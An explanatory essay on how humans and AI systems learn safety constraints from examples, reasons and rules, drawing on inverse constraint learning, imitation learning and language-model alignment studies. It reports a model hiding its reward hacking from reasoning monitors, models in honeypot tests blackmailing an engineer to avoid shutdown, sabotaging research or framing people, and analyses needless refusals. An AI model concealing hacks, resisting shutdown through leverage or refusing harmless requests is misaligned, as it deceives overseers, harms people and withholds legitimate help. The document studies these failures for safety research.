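In the berry simulation, every agent that ate a taboo berry received a mark, whether or not another agent saw it. But people and automated graders can punish only what they detect, so a learner may give up the part of a harmful act that others notice and keep doing the rest.

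Google reported an example of this in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. During training, terms related to reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend) became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

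The model had learned not to talk about shortcuts, which is different from learning not to take them. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same percentage, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on its reasoning is probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the first run. It is less clear that this pressure caused the increase in hacking, since a model can find more shortcuts if it trains for longer.

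## What examples of safe behaviour leave out

A learner can work out that something is forbidden without seeing anyone punished for it. If villagers always walk the long way round a marsh, a newcomer will suspect that something is wrong with the short way. In inverse constraint learning, a program applies the same reasoning to examples of safe behaviour, inferring which prohibitions would best explain why people passed up something they had reason to do. This can work very well for dangers that people would otherwise encounter, but it reveals little about dangers that nobody had a reason to approach.

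### Inferring a hazard from a detour

Suppose there are two routes from a village to the market. The short one costs 4 units of effort and the long one costs 8. People usually take the easier route but not always, and a common assumption is that the chance of choosing a route is proportional to e^(−cost). If both routes are safe, the chance that someone takes the long one is

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) = 0.018

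or about 1.8 per cent. Now suppose ten people go to market separately and all take the long route. If the short route is safe, the probability of this is 0.018¹⁰, or less than four in a billion billion. If they all know of a hazard that rules out the short route, the probability is 1. What the newcomer has seen therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by about 3 × 10¹⁷. Even if she had thought a hazard very unlikely, she should now be almost certain of one.

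A side path also leads off the long route. It goes nowhere useful, so people would enter it only 1.8 per cent of the time even if it were safe. The probability that ten people all walk past it is 83 per cent if it is safe and 100 per cent if they know it is dangerous, so seeing them do so multiplies the odds of a hazard by only 1.2. About 220 people would have to walk past the side path to provide as much evidence as one person taking the long way to market.

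In general, n people staying out of a place multiply the odds of a hazard there by

1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that each of them would have gone in if it were safe. Villagers on Yasawa prize moray eel, so a visitor who saw pregnant women refuse it would have good evidence of a taboo. She would learn almost nothing from seeing them refuse an animal that nobody there likes to eat.

### How the method works

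Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. A programmer first describes the places a person could go, the actions they could take and what each action costs. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It calculates how likely each possible route would be without any hidden constraint, using the same exponential rule.
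2. For each candidate constraint, such as one forbidden place or one forbidden action, it adds up the probability of all the routes that the constraint would rule out.
3. It discards every candidate that any demonstrator violated, and adopts the remaining one that rules out the most probability.
4. It recalculates the routes with this constraint in place and repeats the process, until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

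If a constraint rules out routes that would otherwise be popular but that no demonstrator took, it makes the routes they did take more probable, and so explains their behaviour better. Without a rule for when to stop adding constraints, the best explanation of any set of examples would be that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had already used recordings of people crossing the empty floor to estimate which routes people normally prefer. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free squares as blocked. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed, just as hardly anyone would take the side path.

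The algorithm also requires demonstrators who never make mistakes. If nine people take the long route to market and one reckless person takes the short one, it rules out a hazard on the short route, which the evidence doesn't justify. If people ignore a known hazard 5 per cent of the time, these ten choices still multiply the odds of a hazard by more than 100 trillion. A method that allowed for people occasionally ignoring hazards would be much better suited to records of what people do.

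### When the learner misjudges what people want

The inference depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose the long route to market has a view that is worth 5 units of effort to the villagers. Its net effort is then 3 units, so they would take it 73 per cent of the time even without a hazard on the short route, and ten people taking it would multiply the odds of a hazard by only 23. A learner that didn't know about the view would be far too confident that there was a hazard. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that Tukanoans like the taste of bread made from cassava left to stand might conclude that they have a rule against baking the cassava at once.

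*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the demonstrators are all of one type and that the learner already knows what they want. Its method sorts the demonstrators into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. This should help, because when people with very different tastes all avoid a place, taste is less likely to be the reason.

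Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to get more information from safe examples. They use recorded demonstrations to learn how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions, then randomly alter the demonstrator's actions in simulation and keep the changes that would have earned a higher reward. If the demonstrator did as well as the constraints allowed, any alternative with a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere. The program can therefore learn from simulated violations without anyone committing a real one.

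In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and real unsafe areas (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method led to 34.6 to 96.8 per cent fewer violations, even though the earlier one also had access to 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. One four-legged robot still violated its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

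The proof behind this method assumes a perfect demonstrator. If a cook has never thought of a quicker recipe, the program will treat that recipe as forbidden. This mistake would be useful with cassava but wasteful with most dishes. The method also still needs a known reward. Because it keeps only alternatives with a higher reward, it cannot find a hazard on the side path.

One way to find such hazards is to give demonstrators a reason to go near them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that chooses where each demonstration starts and ends, so that the best route is likely to run along the least certain part of the boundary. This is like moving the market to the end of the side path and seeing whether people still avoid the path. In simulations and with a robot arm, the program learned the constraints more accurately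 from these demonstrations than from ones with randomly chosen start and end points. With real dangers, this method is safe only if the demonstrators already know where the hazard is.

### Constraints that fit only the demonstrator

Someone who watches careful drivers in a forest will never see a car hit a tree. She will also never see a car heading at full speed for a tree five metres away, because by then the driver could not avoid a crash. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning recovers every situation in which the demonstrator can no longer avoid failure, and can't separate these from the failure itself.

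That set of situations depends on the car. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, while one that brakes half as hard needs 50. If the second car learns its limits from the first, it may treat 30 metres as a safe distance and hit the tree. A car with better brakes than the first would stay further away than it needs to if it learned from the same example.

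People can make this mistake too. A visitor who prepared cassava the way Tukanoans do, but ate none of the fish that may help protect them, could be taking a risk that the people she copied were not.

### Drifting away from the examples

Many AI systems copy what the demonstrator did without inferring any prohibitions, which leads to a different problem. Suppose an AI system learns to drive from someone who always stays in the middle of the lane. The examples don't show how to get back from the edge of the road, because the driver never went there. One small error can take the system into a situation that none of its examples cover, where it is more likely to make another.

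Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that in the worst case the number of mistakes an imitator makes grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose an imitator gets one step in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It will average 4.9 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If it recovered immediately each time, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

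Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The copier acts, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the examples, retrains the copier and repeats the process. The examples then include ways to recover from the copier's own mistakes. If the expert can recover from these quickly, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

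A daughter who has seen only her mother's good batches of cassava may not know what to do when the pulp dries too fast. A mother who supervises her daughter's first batches can show her what to do when that happens.

Language model agents drift as well. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs by copying a stronger model, and found that the agents diverged further from it as a task went on. The researchers then had the agents start each task and the stronger model take over at a random point. In one case, an agent failed for 29 turns to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The researchers kept the attempts that passed the software's tests, and trained the agents only on the stronger model's part. This raised the success rate by 13 to 14 per cent, in relative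 terms, over copying the stronger model's complete attempts.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the two models turn by turn and recorded what the stronger one would have done at every turn. Compared with plain copying, this raised the success rate on a standard set of real software problems from 22.9 to 27.3 per cent for one small model and from 23.4 to 29.8 per cent for a larger one.

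These experiments measured whether agents fixed bugs, not whether they avoided harm. Correcting a learner also requires letting it make mistakes, which is acceptable in a sandbox but not with a hospital's records. Some mistakes can't be undone, so an expert can't demonstrate a recovery. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) warns that even a small deviation in an unsafe direction can leave a system with no way to avoid breaking a constraint. If an agent has deleted files without a backup, an expert can show it how to report the mistake but not how to get the files back.

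### Copying the wrong cue

A system can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a classic example, in which a system learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts a while, so the light predicts well whether the driver will be braking a moment later, and the system learns to brake when the light is on.

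Suppose the examples contain 1,000 images, and the driver brakes five times for 20 images each. A system that brakes only if the brake light is already on gets the first image of each stop wrong, and the first image after it. That makes ten errors, so the system is right 99 per cent of the time, but it will never start braking by itself. A developer who checked only how often it agreed with the driver would think it was excellent.

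*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this problem causal misidentification. More examples don't necessarily solve it, because another million images from the same car would contain the same light. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which concerns robots that follow spoken or written instructions, says more generally that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), combining datasets can even create misleading cues if each dataset has little variety and they differ too much from each other. If one laboratory films every task with cups against a white wall and another films every task with books against a green one, a robot trained on both can use the colour of the wall to tell which task to do.

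*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports on a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the training examples, each way appeared more often with a particular background colour. When the background was white, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even with another on top, which then fell. It succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers identified the examples causing the failures and rebalanced the training data, which raised the success rate to 84 per cent. They could do this because they had seen the robot fail, but with a rare or delayed harm, there might be no failures to trace until someone had been hurt.

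Developers can also remove the misleading cue, for example by covering the dashboard light, but *When Listening Becomes Easier* warns that other tasks may need that information. *GABRIL* (2025) instead records where people look while they act and trains the system to attend to the same things. This makes sense for driving, since drivers brake because of something they see on the road. It would help less with cassava, because a cook can't see the cyanide in the pulp.

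### What accidents and warnings add

One record of an accident can provide more evidence than many examples of safe behaviour. Suppose a safe path injures one visitor in 1,000 and a dangerous one injures half of them. A single injury on the side path multiplies the odds that the path is dangerous by 500, while seeing the ten villagers walk past it multiplied those odds by 1.2. Labelled failures also help expose misleading cues. A recording of a crash in which the brake light was off shows that the light was not a safe guide. But someone has to have the accident first, or simulate it, and a learner that observes only survivors may never find out about it.

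A spoken warning can pass on the lesson without another accident. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines advice with its own experience, and compared it with people. Both played ten simple video games made of coloured squares, and had to find out what each colour did and how to win. Some players received a message from an earlier player, such as a warning that a certain colour was deadly.

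The system considers many possible sets of rules for a game. If T is one such set, E is what the system has experienced and L is the message, then

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The first factor is how well the rules predict what has happened in the game. The second is the chance that a person who believed those rules would have written that message, which the system estimates with a language model. The third is how plausible the rules were to begin with. The same reasoning applies to the side path. If villagers who think the path is dangerous would warn a newcomer 60 per cent of the time, and those who think it is safe would do so 2 per cent of the time, one warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by 30.

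With advice from people, the typical number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the system. In four of the games, players who had been warned about dangers died 37 to 67 per cent less often. The warnings may not explain the whole difference, because longer messages generally helped more, and people who write warnings may give other good advice too. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions.

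About 11 per cent of the messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the system that received it both avoided green blocks for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. As with the hot stove effect, they couldn't discover the mistake while avoiding the blocks. Colas and colleagues suggest that future systems should judge how reliable advice is and combine advice from several people. Combining advice would help only if those people had not all heard the same false warning.

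### How AI systems differ from children

The robots in these experiments mostly learned from behaviour alone. A language model is also trained on accident reports, safety manuals and laws, so it may have information about a hazard that no demonstrator had reason to avoid. This is a large advantage over a child who can only watch. These texts help less when the hazard is specific to one workplace, or when a precaution seemed too obvious to write down.

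A language model also has no evolved fears, so any readiness to learn some dangers faster than others has to come from its training. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because evolution didn't prepare people for many modern dangers either, such as deleting a company's database. Children and AI systems both depend on what others tell them about these dangers.

The most worrying difference is that developers can run many copies of one AI system. Suppose 1,000 households each have a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a precaution. If they learn it independently, about ten will get it wrong, and their neighbours may notice. If 1,000 copies of one system share everything they learned in training, there may be a 99 per cent chance that they all get it right and a 1 per cent chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but if every copy is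 wrong, none can learn the precaution correctly from another.

Asking several copies of an AI system for their opinion may not help either, because copies that always agree are no more reliable than one. Total agreement is an extreme case, since in practice copies can differ because of their instructions or random choices. An advantage of copying is that developers who find an error can correct every copy at once, while health workers teaching people to process cassava have to go from village to village.

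Another proposed difference is that children innovate and AI systems only imitate. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued in *Imitation versus Innovation* that language models are best understood as powerful imitation engines and as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they know. They tested whether models could discover new tools and causal relationships, and compared their answers with children's. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says the models could "summarize conventional wisdom" but could not improve on it as a child can.

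That view was reasonable for the models of 2023 but is now out of date. Colas and colleagues' system, which combined a language model with a program for testing possible rules, solved all ten games from experience alone. In a game that required trying out combinations of objects, only a quarter of the people were as efficient. The language model by itself never solved more than one level of any game, so much of the progress on these games came from what the researchers added to it. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which takes more than summarising conventional wisdom.

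Gaps in safe examples matter more when the learner can innovate. An office worker would never copy out a million customer records by hand, because it would take years. Examples from such workers therefore provide almost no evidence about whether copying the records is allowed, much as the villagers' behaviour provides little evidence about the side path. An AI agent that can copy all the records in a few seconds may have a reason to do it that none of its demonstrators had.

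## Training language models with examples, reasons and rules

An AI agent that can copy a million customer records in seconds needs a safety constraint that human office workers never needed. Its developers could train it on examples of agents that left customer data alone, explain that thieves might use a copied database against the people in it, or forbid copying outright. Developers of language models use examples, reasons and rules together. The evidence so far suggests that examples carry over to new situations better when they come with reasons, but neither examples nor reasons give as much certainty as a prohibition that the agent cannot break.

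### What developers write down

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a long document describing how they should behave and why. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh, and compares this to trusting an experienced professional to use judgement instead of a checklist. Anthropic says in its announcement that models need broad principles because specific rules may work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

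Anthropic still keeps a few rules, which it calls hard constraints, for behaviour with especially high stakes. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic argues that such rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. It explains even these rules because it wants Claude to agree with them. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that the constitution also contains many examples of decisions and a ranking of priorities.

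OpenAI's 2025 instruction hierarchy ranks instructions so that a rule of conduct can outrank a user's request, however valuable the task is. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, compare this to a prohibition, but add that an instruction to refuse doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. A written rule affects a language model only if developers put it in the prompt or use it in training, and its effect depends heavily on how they use it.

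### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training at Anthropic to fix a failure the company had reported in 2025. In a fictional scenario, models from several developers had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, but in the scenario it worked alone with access to emails.

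The researchers think the model reverted to behavior it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, though it doesn't show that science fiction was the source.

Their main test averaged three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

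| Training added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude invented scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI system had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts removed only about a third of the misbehaviour.

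They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules. They deleted this instruction before training the model on the answers. The assistant resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. In one, it could have falsified performance data to win an unfair comparison, but it wrote that this would be deceptive and planned to object to the comparison through the proper channels.

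In the advice set, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma. One user, who ran security for a power grid, asked how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declined to pick a number. It discussed an earlier automated response that had cut off 47,000 customers, and suggested automating only the defences that were easy to reverse. Training on a set of such conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test.

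The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so such training can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

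### Were the reasons what helped?

The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is the best evidence for teaching reasons, because the assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts. But the added instruction also required the assistant to be open, follow rules and leave final decisions to people, so it may have improved the assistant's behaviour as well as its explanations. A cleaner test would be to train another model on the better transcripts with only the explanations removed.

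The advice set raises a similar question. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so advice about dilemmas did little by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it.

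Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because this test covered only blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the reasons in the stories mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

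Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, a sign that they had learned more than its wording. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character.

These findings resemble the cassava example, where a woman who knows the chemistry has a reason to soak the roots longer in a drought. The comparison is loose, because the chemistry explains how a poison works, while much of the constitution concerns values. A model could also learn to produce admirable explanations without relying on them. This is less likely because the experiments measured what models did as well as what they wrote, but that evidence covers only the situations the researchers tested.

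### How far alignment training carries

The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems.

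Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over better than others but did not show that any of them carries over everywhere.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used for development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests. It is harder to know whether training has worked against a danger that nobody has thought to test for, like the fourth poisonous plant missing from the elder's list.

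### What happens when copies compete for rewards

A language model that has learned a constraint may lose it if developers later reward something else. Brennan and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment, meaning the people or programs that judge the copies, rewards one of the two actions. Only the copies that took that action produce new copies.

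Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and proper conduct in 20 per cent, and each rewarded copy leaves two copies. In five typical generations, four reward the task and one rewards conduct. A lineage in which every copy always does the task doubles four times and then dies out. If 95 per cent of copies do the task, the lineage grows over the five generations by a factor of

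1.9⁴ × 0.1 = 1.30

If 80 per cent do the task, the factor is

1.6⁴ × 0.4 = 2.62

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when its copies are divided 80/20 to match the environment. Yet each copy in that lineage earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always does the task. Dividing the copies protects the lineage just as holding different investments protects an investor.

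If the environment rewards the task with probability p and a share f of copies do it, the growth lost in each generation compared with perfect matching is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the 95/5 split it is about 0.14, so after five typical generations the lineage is half the size of the matching lineage. If the environment never rewards the task in a given situation, the fastest-growing lineage never does the task in that situation. The same principle can therefore produce a compromise in one situation and an absolute constraint in another.

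Matching works because the same chance outcome affects every copy. If a separate customer judged each copy independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always doing the task. Growth measures which behaviour spreads, and carelessly chosen rewards can spread bad conduct as easily as good, so the success of matching doesn't show that an agent should behave this way.

### How later training undoes a constraint

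Brennan and colleagues use "socialization" for the process in which an agent learns its conduct from what people reward. Their simplest learner counts. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, it does the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

The added numbers stand for a neutral starting guess. This learner responds to how often people reward the task, not to how valuable it is. An agent that adds up the two considerations with fixed weights is more easily swayed by urgent requests. If it gives the task any weight, a sufficiently urgent request will almost certainly lead it to share a document it should never share.

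Suppose people have rewarded proper conduct in all 100 encounters with a situation. The counting learner then breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time. Its developers next train it with a program that checks only whether it completed the task. After 12 more encounters, the chance of a violation is about 11 per cent, and someone who checked one decision at each encounter would more likely than not have seen a violation. After 100 more, the learner breaks the rule half the time.

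A learner with ten times as much socialization takes 1,000 task-only encounters to reach the halfway point, but it will still probably break the rule at least once within the first 37. Running many copies makes an early violation even more likely. If 100 copies each have a 1 in 102 chance of breaking the rule in the first encounter, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does.

Forgetful learners lose a constraint much faster. One that moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome reaches the halfway point in at most seven task-only encounters, however long people had socialized it. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks. After 21 task-only encounters per situation, a network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule about 12 per cent of the time. After only three or four such encounters, similar networks that trained only on their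 newest observation broke it more than 97 per cent of the time. This suggests that developers should continue to include safety examples in later training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional training survived further reinforcement learning. But that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the benefits would survive training that rewarded only task completion.

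### When to forbid something outright

A true prohibition sets the probability of an action to zero, whatever the agent experiences. Suppose people never reward the task in some situation. Over 139 encounters, the neutral counting learner breaks the rule 4.5 times on average. If it starts with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favour of proper conduct, the average falls to 0.014. This is very low for one copy, but 100 such copies have only a 25 per cent chance of committing no violations. If one violation would be a catastrophe, only the prohibition is certain to prevent it.

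If the prohibition's designer is wrong and people want the task done 5 per cent of the time, a lineage that never does it lasts only 20 encounters on average. The mathematical model exaggerates this harm, because people seldom stop using an AI system because it refused a task. When Brennan and colleagues changed the model so that copies that refused a wanted task still left some descendants, always refusing could be the best policy even if people occasionally wanted the task done.

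Prohibitions therefore suit actions that could do irreversible harm and that developers are sure nobody should help with, such as making a nerve agent. Copying customer records is less suited to a prohibition, because a company that changes its software may need an AI agent to copy them all.

Training can make a forbidden answer extremely unlikely, but it probably can't rule one out completely, because a language model gives some probability to every possible next word. For an agent, developers can reduce the chance of a forbidden action further by removing the access it would need, such as access to a customer database.

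The mathematical model also differs a lot from real language models in other ways. Its agents choose between two actions, always know which situation they are in, and see accurately which action the environment rewarded. A language model can ask a question, give partial help, misread the situation or mislead its grader. Developers also mostly adjust one model instead of breeding competing copies, and reinforcement learning usually pushes a model towards the action that gets the most reward rather than towards matching, as happened with the small networks that learned only from their own rewards.

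So there is little reason to expect language models to follow an 80/20 split. The warning about later training is more plausible, and Brennan and colleagues propose testing it on an openly available language model. They would vary the value of the task, the amount of human feedback and the order of the two kinds of training.

### Needless refusals

A language model that has learned to refuse requests about nerve agents may also refuse a farmer who asks how to treat pesticide poisoning. The questions share many words, and a model that learned from examples of refusals may have learned to react to those words. The prohibition then spreads to cases it was not meant to cover, much as some women in Fiji seem to have extended the taboo on moray eels to harmless freshwater eels.

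Measuring the problem requires knowing how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses similar but harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million questions about poisons, 1,000 of them from people who intend harm, and refuses 99 per cent of the harmful questions and 2 per cent of the others. It would make 990 justified refusals and 19,980 needless ones, so about 95 per cent of its refusals would be needless even though both error rates are low. Tests for misbehaviour such as blackmail also need to check whether an agent carries out harmless tasks, because an agent that refused every task would pass.

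The error management reasoning that supports avoiding unknown berries also supports tolerating some needless refusals. In this example there are about 20 needless refusals for each justified one. If a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm, the policy is worthwhile as long as each justified refusal prevents more than about 20 units. Help with a biological weapon could do millions of times more harm than a needless refusal. A broad rule is also harder to evade with a cover story.

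But a refusal prevents harm only if the person can't easily get the answer elsewhere. Developers can't assume that the farmer will find the information in a textbook while the poisoner won't. A needless refusal can also do serious harm, for example when a parent asks about a berry that a child has just eaten. And a model that always refuses a kind of request gets no evidence that helping would have been harmless, which is the hot stove effect again.

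Anthropic doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe. When Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise the training documents, they warned it that refusing to take part in an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice. A model can also give partial help, as the assistant that advised on the power grid did when it left the final number to the people responsible but helped them think about it. For most subjects, partial help seems better than a broad ban. The argument for accepting many needless refusals is strong only where a single harmful answer could contribute to many deaths.

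Including reasons in training might reduce needless refusals. A model trained to connect the ban on nerve agents with preventing mass murder might still answer the farmer, since treating poisoning saves lives. To test this, researchers could train one model on bare refusals and another on the same refusals with explanations, then ask both harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Rules, examples and arguments for exceptions

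One argument for rules is that they are easy to check. A developer can test whether an agent ever copies the customer database much more easily than whether it has good judgement about privacy. Rules also leave less room for argument under pressure. In one of the blackmail tests, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could be blackmail, but described this as an ethical grey area. It went ahead on the grounds that shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal. A flat ban on blackmail would at least have left no grey area to use as a justification.

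People who write rules have to foresee each danger. An agent forbidden to copy a database might still send out its contents one record at a time. Examples can cover things that nobody wrote down, such as how much to tell a worried customer or when to interrupt a colleague. Inverse constraint learning can infer an unstated prohibition from what careful people avoid.

Examples also pass on accidental habits and mistakes. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* copied the insiders' quirks along with their norm. Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they used scores from an automated grader, taken from Anthropic's usual training, to choose examples of good conduct. This worked even less well than keeping the transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. They think the grader was bad at assessing proper conduct in such situations.

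Reasons can correct both problems by helping a learner extend a rule to new cases and ignore irrelevant details in an example. But bad reasons can more easily mislead a learner that acts on reasons. Some women in Fiji thought that eating moray eel would give a baby smelly joints. The wrong explanation did no harm as long as they kept the taboo, but a woman who relied on it might decide that a good meal was worth the risk of smelly joints. A language model that relies on reasons could make the same kind of mistake, or accept a user's persuasive argument for an exception. For a few extreme dangers, it is probably safer to give the model the reasons but have it keep the rule even when someone has a good argument against it.

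Rules and examples can also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose AI assistants learn their values and then influence them. As circumstances change, people adjust their values, but an assistant that still reflects their old values pulls them back. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind by

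v(1 + α/λ) / w

where w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, people fall four times as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the assistant updates three times as fast, they fall only twice as far behind.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. Their simulation concerns personal values in general, so it has little bearing on bans on extreme harm, which should rarely need to change. It is more relevant to the agent with the customer records, whose constraints may need revising whenever the law or the company's software changes.
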